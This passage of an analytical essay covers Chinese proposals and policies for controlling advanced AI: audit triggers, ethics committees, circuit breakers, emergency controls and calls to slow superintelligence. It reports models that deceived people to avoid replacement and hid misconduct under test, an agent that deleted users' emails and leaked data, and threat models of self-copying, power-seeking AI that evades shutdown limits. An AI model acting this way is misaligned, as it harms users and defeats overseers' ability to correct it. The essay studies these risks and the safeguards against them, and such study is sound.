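With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. If the machine learns to manage almost as well without people, so that P rises to 2.8, δ must be at least 0.91. Once P equals R, no δ below 1 is enough. People could therefore rely on the machine's self-interest only while it needed them. Wang and Ma admit that humans would have no advantage in a contest with super AI.

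That is probably why they don't rely on self-interest alone. They want developers to give AI compassion, which Zhao expects a self-aware machine to delete. They also call for laws that place necessary limits on AI development, independent ethics committees like those in medicine, and a global organisation for the ethics of technology. They disagree with Wei mainly about where AI development should lead, since they too would regulate it.

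### A contract with superintelligence

In the Fudan report, Yang's team recommends making coexistence work through an ethical contract between people and machines, which both sides could revise. The report defines superintelligence as having first-person experience and the ability to preserve itself, so the contract would be with the kind of being that Wei wants nobody to create.

In the day-to-day part of the scheme, an AI system checks its own work for moral conflicts by comparing how accurately it and a reference model predict each new word. If the system assigns probability q to the word that actually comes next and the reference model assigns r, the difference in their errors is ln(r/q). The system adds up these differences and stops for an audit when the total, which the team calls "friction", passes a threshold.

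A second program then examines the conflict. The team's example is a rescuer who must break down a door to save someone but must not damage property. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the program marks the instruction as both true and false to keep the contradiction from spreading. It then looks for a higher purpose that would reconcile the rules. If it finds none, it suspends the action and sends a plain-language account to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's decision becomes a new rule for the system. The team hopes to detect more than 90 per cent of conflicts and to extend the scheme worldwide within three years.

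The audit trigger measures surprise, a poor guide to moral difficulty. The team's sample program sets the threshold at 0.5. If the system gives a word a probability of 0.25 and the reference model gives it 0.5, their log probabilities differ by ln 2, or about 0.69, so one unusual word could stop the work. A cruel but familiar request might not trigger an audit. The team plans to measure in trials how often the system calls for human help, but adjusting the threshold would not make surprise a measure of right and wrong. Suspending the work can also do harm, because the person behind the door may die while the committee deliberates.

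For larger disputes, the team proposes an "ethicist AI" as a response to the "scientist AI" of the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio. It would identify where moral opinions agree and differ, then look for a Nash equilibrium, a settlement in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Such a settlement is stable but not necessarily fair or even sensible. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the only equilibrium is for both sides to betray each other. If the contract breaks down, the ethicist AI would bring all the parties together to renegotiate it.

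At that point the human committee no longer makes the final decision. A person who has refused all technological enhancement and a superintelligence would each have one vote on the new terms. The team argues that with unequal votes the contract would be a command, which a superintelligence would have no reason to obey because people could not force it to. But equal votes don't give it a reason to obey when it loses. Software can also be copied. If every copy had a vote, the machines could quickly outnumber humanity. If all the copies shared one vote, billions of people could always outvote them, and a superintelligence might well regard the contract as a command.

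## Zeng Yi's case for slowing superintelligence

Zeng Yi also hopes that people and superintelligence will one day live together, but he wants developers to slow down until they know how to make it safe. Among Chinese AI scientists, he comes closest to the philosophers' proposals. He designs AI modelled on the brain. SCAI's conference profile *Yi ZENG* (2025) lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of China's national committee on AI governance. 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) reports that he also held a chair at Renmin University in Beijing by July 2026, and that he said in a speech that people must never forget their duty to control AI.

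### The six-month pause

The March 2023 letter asked only for a pause in training, so laboratories could have kept using their existing systems. Zeng told Wen Hui Bao that companies were rushing into large models but few explained how they would guard against the risks, and that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He wanted time to deal with some of those risks before going further.

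Zeng gave examples that did not involve superintelligence: AI could produce fakes so convincing that people no longer trusted what they saw or heard, and businesses were letting it make decisions it could not be responsible for. When the newspaper asked whether people could keep AI a tool for ever, he said, without making a prediction, that they had no choice but to do their utmost on safety frameworks, testing and responsible use. He also wanted cities to leave room for people who prefer to do without AI.

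Zeng thought six months was too short, but much better than no preparation at all. Chinese regulators showed how much can be done in that time when they published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final rules into effect in August. Learning to control a machine far more intelligent than people could take much longer. That July, Zeng told the UN Security Council that people had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and that doing so might take decades. His statement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence.

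The leading laboratories did not pause. Huang Tiejun, who also signed the letter, said in mid-2025 that the letter was why OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls this implausible, because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute released its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and the statement later had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the institute's newsletter. According to The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, the Chinese signatories included Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the internet company Baidu who is now also at Tsinghua.

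The signatories wanted the prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until there is a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, cites a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The signatories didn't specify whose public has to approve, but if the prohibition is to bind China, a poll of Americans is hardly enough to establish public buy-in.

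The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, described it as a call to postpone (暂缓) development. Both descriptions are milder than the text, since the prohibition would last indefinitely if the conditions were never met.

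It would, however, leave most AI alone, whereas the 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* points out that the later statement would hardly affect companies for years if its critics are right that superintelligence is a long way off. This may help explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed it even though he had called the idea of stopping AI too naive in May 2023.

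The scope of the prohibition depends on how superintelligence is defined. Hardin describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while the statement's introduction uses "essentially all" instead of "most". A system could meet the first definition long before the second, so the choice of definition could decide whether a company may train its next model.

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, objected that only a global organisation with essentially unchecked power could enforce the prohibition. But countries already ban unsafe products and inspect one another's nuclear sites without such a body. Ball's other objection, which is harder to answer, was that he could not see how research would continue under a rule that forbids superintelligence until it is proven safe. Scientists may need to experiment on systems close to superintelligence before they can agree on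 safety, and the signatories didn't say how close they could go. Slowing development avoids this problem because the experiments continue, but someone then has to decide what pace is slow enough.

### "Better slow than sorry"

*People's Daily* printed Zeng's interview in Chinese on 9 January 2026, a month before the English excerpts appeared in *China Daily*. He begins by saying that people hope superintelligence will be "superaltruistic" but can't rule out that it will be "super-malevolent". The Chinese version adds research findings that some current language models deceived people to preserve themselves when they faced replacement, and hid their misconduct when they recognised that they were in a test. Zeng asks what people should expect of superintelligence if today's AI already does this.

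This evidence fits badly with Zeng's view that superintelligence is different because it would be conscious. In 2023 he said that large models have no concept of "I". If that is still true, some models have tried to preserve themselves without being self-aware, which counts against Zhao's claim that machines without self-awareness are safe. It also strengthens the case for caution, because AI may become dangerous before it becomes conscious.

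The interviewer, Peng Fei, asked why people couldn't learn to manage superintelligence as they had managed earlier technologies. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, had found that history reassuring in 2023. He said manufacturers put brakes on cars before selling them widely and were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. Zeng told Peng that superintelligence would not be a tool, and that its effects would reach far beyond separate fields such as employment, privacy or education. He said even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic, because its abilities would amplify the error.

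Liang's method depends on people surviving the first failure with enough control to fix its cause. If a car model has bad brakes, some people die and the manufacturer recalls it. An AI system that ran every hospital in a country and put slightly too much weight on short waiting lists might turn away the sickest patients everywhere at once. The government could still correct the system, provided the system didn't prevent it.

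Zeng also thinks superintelligence will inevitably learn from the bad behaviour recorded on the internet. A system can learn about deception without becoming deceptive, as a detective can understand fraud without committing it. But once it knows how to deceive, it needs only a reason to do so, and the goal of avoiding replacement might be enough.

Zeng wants safety to be the "first principle" of superintelligence, built into its "genes" so that nobody can delete or override it. He says developers should not weaken safeguards to make a model more capable. He thinks they can address familiar problems, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, by repeatedly attacking their own models, fixing the weaknesses and retesting. But he doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, today's main method of teaching models values, will work on superintelligence. In this method, people judge a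 model's answers, and developers train it to produce more of the kind the judges prefer. Zeng doesn't explain why this would fail, but one likely reason is that people can't reliably judge a plan they don't understand.

The interview gives no method for making safety impossible to delete. At a meeting US Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington in late April 2026, Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophe, and no practical way to do it. The other speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute. All of them considered a loss of control plausible, as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026).

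Zeng's last argument is about competition. One country might create the first superintelligence alone, he says, but making it safe for everyone requires cooperation, so the world needs an efficient international institution that can get its decisions carried out. He welcomes the scientific panel and regular dialogue on AI that the United Nations agreed to set up in August 2025, but wants governments to go further. In Chinese, he places a special duty to prevent reckless development on "developed countries" with advanced technology, while in the English excerpts he refers to all countries with advanced AI. Because China classes itself as a developing country, a Chinese reader could take the duty to fall mainly on others.

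Zeng concludes that it is better to slow down a little and build a solid foundation for safety than to rush into irreversible danger. But so small a slowdown is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. Hardin reports that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years. If it is ten years away at the present pace and safety takes 20, developers would have to work at half speed or slower. They would also have to keep safety research at full speed, which may be difficult if that research needs the newest models. Zeng's own account therefore implies that the world needs something closer to the October 2025 prohibition than to a slight delay.

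### Self-awareness as a route to morality

Zhao would forbid a highly capable AI to become self-aware. Zeng expects that superintelligence may be self-aware, and his research aims to give robots simple forms of self-perception because he thinks morality depends on it. His lecture slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, describe the steps by which a system could become moral. It first perceives itself and learns to tell itself from others. It can then develop what he calls cognitive empathy, working out what others think, and emotional empathy, sharing what they feel. Altruism, moral intuition and moral reasoning come later.

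Zeng criticized chatbots on the same grounds in 2023. If someone tells a chatbot that they are unhappy, it may ask how to cheer them up, but in his view it has only learned which words go together and, without a self, can't put itself in another person's place.

The slides list several experiments along this path. In 2017 Zeng and three colleagues published a model of a robot's own body that let the robot recognise itself in a mirror. A model of how one agent understands another's mind followed in 2020, and a model of robot pain in 2022. In 2023 his group reproduced the rubber hand illusion, in which people who see a rubber hand stroked in time with their own hidden hand begin to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Zeng calls the altruistic behaviour his robots have shown so far "very initial".

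None of this amounts to self-awareness in Zhao's sense. A robot can pick out its reflection by matching the movements it sees with those it makes, without examining its own aims. Zhao's ban wouldn't apply to such robots, which are far from all-capable. But Wei Hui's limit on consciousness might well stop the research. The mirror paper, published the year Wei proposed that limit, has "Towards Robot Self-consciousness" in its title.

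In the interview, Zeng hopes that superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself instead of merely following external rules. This partly answers Zhao, who expects a self-aware machine to delete any values that people implant, because a machine has less reason to discard values it has reached on its own. But people don't choose those values. In 2024 Zeng told an interviewer that superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. People tread on ants despite developing moral feelings without being programmed, so a superintelligence that developed its own morality might still harm humans.

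The path is also dangerous partway through. If researchers achieve cognitive empathy but not emotional empathy, they will have built a better manipulator, like a confidence trickster who understands a victim's hopes and fears very well but doesn't share them. Developers could reduce this risk by holding back a system's other abilities until the later steps work, which would give "slowing down" a definite meaning, but Zeng doesn't propose such a rule.

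Zeng and Zhao both use the Buddha as a model for a harmless superintelligence, but they admire different qualities. Zhao wants a mind without desires. Zeng sets the Buddha beside the virtuous person of Confucianism and cites Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher who taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil. Wang held that the mind itself is neither good nor evil, that good and evil arise when it forms intentions, and that conscience tells them apart. Zhao would prefer a machine that never forms intentions, while Zeng would give it a conscience. But Wang thought people were born with a conscience, and Zeng still has to show that a machine could acquire one.

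Zeng argues in his slides that human values must also adapt to a society shared with AI, and that this will be harder than aligning AI with people because human minds evolve so slowly. The title of a 2025 paper by Zeng, Feifei Zhao and colleagues, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, refers to this two-way adjustment. The idea is uncomfortable for someone who insists on human control, because if people's values are supposed to move towards an arrangement that also suits AI, a conflict between human and AI values no longer shows that the AI is the one that needs correcting.

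Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, accepts part of Zeng's reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. Logogram reports that Zhang has speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness. He sees no need to do so, because machine intelligence doesn't have to be the same as human intelligence.

### Preparing for strong AI

Huang Tiejun and the computer scientist Gao Wen had treated machine consciousness as a practical safety problem several years earlier. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu Yuqing, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2021) name three sources of danger: people can't interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and a system's autonomous consciousness may be uncontrollable. They propose assessing each system's abilities, motives and behaviour.

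Their remedies would let development continue. The team says researchers should make models easier to interpret, agree on technical standards and strictly constrain a system's basic values. It wants developers to select a system's motives and give it human values before putting it to use. It also recommends international cooperation and training more specialists, so that people are ready when strong AI arrives.

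Logogram finds the paper confused about consciousness. In one passage the team wants AI to develop a consciousness similar to that of humans, apparently meaning the ability to learn efficiently from a few examples. Elsewhere the team uses the word for something that helps a system escape control. A rule based on the paper might therefore both ban and require the same property. The paper is just as unclear about how to instill values. The team calls evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, a feasible method, but then says that using them to recreate human values would be extremely difficult and that only copying an entire brain would succeed.

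Huang has since moved further from slowing down. In 2025 he said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. This works as long as protection keeps pace, but Liu Yidong argues that it usually lags behind. Huang has also said that spending on risk should match the enthusiasm for development, but he doubts that it will. According to Logogram, his academy has produced little safety research.

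### The London statement on AI-driven attacks

Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Russell had all called for the prohibition on superintelligence. In April 2026 they met other scientists at the Royal Society in London and signed a statement about the dangers of existing AI. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院, 2026) published the full text in *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*. The signatories expected that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They thought some damage was already likely. They expected biological attacks to become easier too, though more slowly.

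The signatories' main demand is a legal agreement between governments and developers on how dangerous a model's hacking abilities may become before the model must be tested and, if necessary, its release delayed. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because they can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Defenders would get early access to the most capable systems so that they could repair weaknesses first, and companies would check the identity of other users. For biology, the signatories want developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of open models' training data, and governments to require synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders.

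Compared with Zhao's ban, these measures would more easily have caught the molecule-designing program that worries Liu Yidong, because they depend on what a system can do and who can use it. The signatories don't mention self-awareness. They list loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI as only one of the future risks, and their measures are less suited to it. Delaying a release keeps a dangerous model away from criminals, but it protects much less against harm the model itself causes, which may happen while its developers are still testing it.

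## What Chinese government principles mean by controllable AI

Chinese officials have asked for "controllable" (可控) AI since 2017. Since 2024, official guidance has also warned that AI might become self-aware and try to take power from people. This warning resembles Zhao Tingyang's fear, but officials have responded with emergency switches, logs and review committees. None of their main texts on AI forbids self-aware AI, general AI or superintelligence.

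Chinese authors seldom define control. Tsinghua CISS (2025), in *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）*, found no Chinese definition of "loss of control" (失控) specific to AI, so it started from the ordinary meaning of control, which is to keep something within bounds. Doing so requires people to assess it accurately and correct it along the way. If a delivery robot takes a wrong turn, its operator hasn't lost control of it as long as someone can call it back.

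"Controllable" also has a political meaning. China's 2015 National Security Law uses "secure and controllable" (安全可控) for core network technology that the country can rely on without fear of foreign interference. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) reflects the same concern, listing foreign export restrictions on chips and software among the safety risks of AI. An AI system made entirely of Chinese parts could meet this standard and still fail to follow its operators' instructions. Sheehan and Singer (2025) add in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control, which gives the party its own reason to worry.

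### The plan, the principles and the norms

The *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of the State Council, China's cabinet, is dated 8 July 2017, the day of the Shanghai debate. It tells officials to minimise risk and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". China aimed to be able to assess and control the security of AI by 2025. By 2030, it aimed to lead the world in AI and make major breakthroughs in brain-inspired and autonomous intelligence. The plan did not include the stopping point at consciousness that Wei Hui proposed on 8 July.

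The State Council sent the plan to all provincial governments and ministries with the instruction "please carefully implement". A plan of this kind directs officials and public spending, but doesn't make it an offence for a company to build an uncontrollable system.

In June 2019, a national expert committee on AI governance, to which Zeng Yi belongs, issued eight principles titled *新一代人工智能治理原则*. They include "safe and controllable", fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The committee wanted developers to make systems more transparent, reliable and controllable, and gradually make it possible to audit, supervise and trace them. It also called for continuing research into the risks of more advanced future AI, but proposed no limit on developing it.

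The same committee explained control more concretely in its *Ethical Norms* of September 2021. It said people should keep full power to make their own decisions and be free to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or halt a system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) quotes the committee's statement that humans are "the ultimately responsible entities", which agrees with Li Jianhua's view of responsibility. Di Toro classes such statements as "soft laws" rather than binding regulations.

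The norms give these rights to human beings in general, but in practice the power to stop a system has to belong to particular people, and the norms don't specify who they are. A user can leave a conversation with a chatbot by closing the window, but the model keeps answering everyone else. A pedestrian can't halt a passing driverless car, and few people would want every pedestrian to have that power.

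China then promoted the idea abroad. In a 2022 position paper, which Di Toro also discusses, the foreign ministry asked governments to consider "worst-case scenarios", an approach similar to Liu Yidong's bottom-line thinking. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative. *人工智能风险治理报告* (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2024) restates the initiative's aims, which include making AI steadily safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The initiative repeats that AI must always remain under human control. It is a non-binding diplomatic proposal, but TC260 gives it as the reason for writing a safety framework.

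### Self-awareness in the 2024 and 2025 frameworks

TC260 drafts China's cybersecurity standards under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Its 2024 framework lists a risk that AI will acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, "become self-aware", seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 doesn't suggest that the other dangers depend on self-awareness, so it is more cautious than Zhao, who thinks people can control any machine that isn't self-aware.

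A table at the end of the framework lists technical remedies for every risk. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas that directly affect public safety or health should have efficient emergency controls. A power company could use such controls to cut off a system that misbehaves. But the remedy is weak for so large a danger, because a model that copies itself onto outside computers might just as well start in a research laboratory, which the remedy doesn't mention. Emergency controls also work only after something has gone wrong, and they don't stop anyone from building a self-aware system.

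TC260 adds some general measures for all risks that arise from applying AI, such as training safety specialists and cooperating with other countries. Under one measure, the authorities would register systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require protection at every stage from design to maintenance. TC260 gives no figure for this threshold, whereas the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Both schemes allow developers to continue past the threshold if they take on extra duties.

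The second version of the framework appeared in September 2025. According to China Daily (2025), it warns that self-awareness "cannot be ruled out in the future" and that systems might try to break free of human control. Its remedies are more specific than those in the first version. Sheehan and Singer report that it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations, and that an appendix tells developers to leave the final decision to people at critical stages.

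A circuit breaker automatically shuts a system off when it crosses a preset limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. One-click control presumably lets an operator shut the system off by hand. Both are less drastic versions of Zhao's detonator. A system that understands the limit may stay just below it until it no longer needs to. These controls are still useful because most failures will come from systems that aren't trying to avoid the switch.

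The new version also grades risk by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists this grading among the most significant changes. A more intelligent system may therefore face stricter requirements than a simpler one doing the same job. A high grade is a reason for more precautions but does not ban the system.

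Neither version is binding. The regulator calls the second a technical document in its announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But such guidance can turn into rules quickly in China. Sheehan and Singer note that within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by the following autumn. They also quote Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes in the second version because it brought existential risk into policy.

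### Ethics review of research

The rules on ethics review have more force. Ten government bodies issued *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (2026) on 20 March 2026, and the measures took effect the same day. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng and Liu Yidong work, among the ten. The measures build on MOST's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), the science ministry's general rules for all fields. The new measures cover research and development that may put human dignity, public order, health or the environment at risk, so they apply before a product exists.

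The Shenzhen company imagined earlier, whose assistant picks its own next task, would have to apply to its own ethics committee. The team would describe the algorithms, data, tests and expected users, and include a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five committee members would meet, including experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. To judge controllability, they would ask whether the system can cope with extreme conditions, whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the team has plans for monitoring and emergencies. They would normally have 30 days to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it. After approval, they would generally check the project at least once a year, and they could suspend or end it.

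Certain projects then need a second review by outside experts. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 gives the official list:

- systems joining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The assistant belongs in the last group if it sets drug doses in a hospital, but probably not if it answers office email, however intelligent it is. So even the rule on highly autonomous systems depends on their intended use, and a very capable model with no specific intended use could go without the second review.

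These continuing checks are weaker than the regulation of medicines, to which Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) compares them. A drug company has to convince a government agency, whereas an AI company mostly has to convince a committee it set up itself. The measures require the committee to work independently, but members may find it hard to refuse a project their employer's future depends on. A company can also skip the outside review if it already has to register or obtain approval under other AI rules that include an ethics check.

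The measures contain no penalties of their own, but violators face punishment under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data and scientific progress. The law on scientific progress, revised in 2021, already prohibits research that violates scientific ethics, so a company that ignored a committee's refusal would be taking a legal risk. Nobody knows how often committees will refuse anything. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) presented the measures to foreign readers as a "trial guideline". Xinhua also reported that the industry ministry started a pilot programme only in May, in provinces that already had national AI pilot zones.

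### Control in daily use

Someone who approves whatever a machine recommends doesn't really control it. TC260 addresses this in the 2024 framework by telling users in key sectors not to rely completely on AI and to record the cases in which people reject its decisions. These records are useful because they can help an organization notice when nobody is checking the system. If a hospital's doctors haven't rejected a single recommendation in a year, for example, the hospital has reason to find out whether the system is excellent or the doctors aren't checking it.

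The same users should be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. This partly answers Zhao's worry that people can't safely shut down an AI they depend on. A hospital can turn its system off for a day if its staff can still work out doses by hand. But the hospital may have bought the system to save money on those staff, and they lose the skill if they never use it.

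Stopping a machine isn't always safest. Liang Zheng, the Tsinghua scholar who compared AI safety with brakes and airbags, discussed this in an interview for the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Wang Meihua (2026), *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*. A driver using driver assistance must keep both hands on the wheel, but in a highly automated car the system drives and people generally can't interfere. Liang thinks the main responsibility should then shift to the system and the vehicle, and he expects surgical robots to raise the same question. A literal reading of the 2021 norms would give a passenger the right to halt the system at any moment, which could cause a crash on a motorway. In such cases, control lies mainly with the people who design, test and approve the car.

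Logs help to establish who was responsible when something goes wrong. The 2026 measures have committees check that developers record enough about the data, algorithms and models to trace every stage. The draft also said the records should make it possible to find the exact stage at fault and the person responsible, in a clause that the legal scholar Zhu Yue (2025) quotes in *人工智能时代的科技伦理*. The final text omits that clause. With good logs, a court hearing the kind of case Li describes could at least tell whether the doctor had overlooked a warning. It would learn less about why the model recommended a fatal dose, because nobody can yet work out why a neural network gave an answer from a record of its calculations.

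AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, make this more urgent. Liang mentioned an agent nicknamed "lobster" that became hugely popular in China in early 2026. It deleted some users' important emails and leaked information. Liang said an agent can't bear responsibility for this, so regulation should focus on who is responsible and what permissions an agent has. He said users must set those permissions carefully, but he also wants developers and providers to be held responsible for their products.

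Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering discussed the risks of agents in an interview excerpted in China Daily as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Wu described today's large models as essentially language models that calculate the most probable output. Wu said they don't genuinely understand the physical world, make things up, and struggle with practical jobs in industry. These weaknesses are a reason to supervise an agent even if it has no aims of its own.

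### The rules on human-like services

China's rules on "human-like interactive services" come closer to the philosophers' concerns because they deal with machines that seem to have a mind. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in December 2025. The final measures were out by late April 2026, when the law firm Han Kun wrote in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that China's system of AI regulation had basically taken shape with them. Unlike the safety frameworks, the measures bind the companies that offer such services.

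The draft covered services that imitate human personality, thinking and communication style and that engage users emotionally. It would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave without obstruction. If a user spoke clearly of suicide or self-harm, a person would have had to take over the conversation. These duties address the kind of attachment that Yang Qingfeng's team saw in the Gavalas case.

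The draft also prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or encourage addiction. This limits what companies may build, since it applies when engineers decide what a product is for, but it restricts only the product's purpose and not its capability. A company could still train an equally persuasive model to teach languages, provided it didn't design the lessons to make people dependent.

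The rules are compatible with Wei Yidong's middle option, in which machines may display feelings but must not have them, but they regulate only the display. They cover a companion robot that only imitates affection, but not a conscious machine that runs a warehouse and never talks to anyone. That scope makes sense for preventing harm to lonely users, though it doesn't help people who want no conscious machine to exist.

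### Do any official texts limit capability?

Officials and philosophers both want people to remain in charge of AI. The proposals resemble the official texts more in their procedures than in the limits they set.

| Proposal | Nearest official provision | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao: ban all-capable AI that can reflect on itself | TC260's warnings about self-awareness | Emergency controls instead of a ban |
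| Wei Hui: keep research away from consciousness | None | The 2017 plan promotes brain-inspired AI without a stopping point |
| Liu Yidong: license experts in dangerous fields | Ethics committees check researchers' qualifications | No national licence and no lifelong ban |
| Wang and Zhang: let a mixed panel judge research in advance | Ethics committees with technical, legal and ethical experts | The institution sets up the committee, and the public need not take part |
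| Zeng: slow the development of superintelligence | Committees may suspend a project | No limit on the overall pace |

Wang and Zhang have come closest to getting what they asked for. Under the 2026 measures, committees are to consider whether a project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. Zhu Yue's account of the draft doesn't include this criterion. A committee could use it to reject a plan for self-aware AI on the ground that nobody needs such a machine. But it wouldn't have to, and a committee at another company could approve the same plan.

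Some passages do restrict particular abilities. In its 2024 framework, TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of a model's training. A model trained this way should know less about making weapons, so the advice resembles Liu's attempt to contain knowledge that causes ruin. TC260 also advises developers to remove features that people might abuse and to keep services within a preset scope. However, these recommendations address specific dangers, and a developer could follow all of them and still build a machine far more intelligent than any person.

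The official texts cover training data, design and the approval of research as well as the use of AI. They do not cap how advanced AI may become, and there is a reasonable argument for this. A committee can judge an actual project by its data and test results, while a legislator who banned self-aware AI today would have no agreed way to recognise it. The drawback is that committees see one project at a time. If a hundred companies each make their models slightly more autonomous, every step may look acceptable, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether the combined change is wise.

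Liang has suggested something closer to a cap. In the *People's Daily* interview he said that people can't yet guarantee that AI will act as they intend, and that some large models had begun in 2026 to find security flaws and attack by themselves. He wants basic research to make models explainable, and he wants red lines like those for gene editing, where the authorities marked off a forbidden zone before anyone knew the consequences of altering human reproductive cells, intending to go further once methods and understanding had matured. He didn't say which AI research would lie inside the zone, but he probably has a narrow one in mind, because he later warned against regulating new problems too strictly at the outset and recommended small, quick steps. He spoke as a scholar, and his suggestion isn't policy, even though it appeared in a party newspaper. He also said that work on a third version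 of the safety framework might begin in 2026, which would be an obvious place for red lines.

### "Let technology forever remain a tool"

In July 2026 the official language came even closer to the philosophers'. *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a commentary in its 15 July issue titled *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans"), under the pen name Wen Ping (文平). It shows what the party is willing to have said in its own journal, but it creates no legal duty, and its demands carry less weight than those in a signed article by a leader would.

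Wen Ping's commentary attacks the belief that algorithms can and should run business, society and government. Wen Ping argues that people who hold this belief come to describe themselves in terms of "parameters" and "user profiles" and stop judging for themselves. The danger Wen Ping sees is that people will submit to machines that have no minds. The title reads like Wei Yidong's demand that machines never receive a mind, but the commentary doesn't discuss self-awareness or superintelligence.

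Wen Ping follows Marx in treating machines as extensions of human powers, and holds that AI, however complex, remains in essence a product of human labour and an extension of human intellect. If so, no machine could ever stop being a tool, and "forever" in the title can only be a demand on people. Wen Ping's remedies fit this reading: clearer laws, ethics review throughout a product's life, holding companies responsible for the harm they do, and better public understanding of AI. Wen Ping also cites Cook Ding, a craftsman who masters his knife because he understands what he is doing. Wang and Zhang used the same cook to ask whether anyone should build a smart knife at all. Wen Ping doesn't ask that, and stresses that rejecting the myth of all-powerful algorithms must not mean turning against technology.

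The commentary supports its case with a speech Xi gave to China's leading scientists a week earlier. Xi said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident, and called for science and technology that is "safe and controllable" and benefits the people. He also told his audience to coordinate development with security. The combination has hardly changed since the 2017 plan.

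Xi's government used similar words after he and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to the Chinese account, reported by Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". China had used this phrase in the norms of 2021 and the initiative of 2023, and now applied it to the United States, a rival, as well. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

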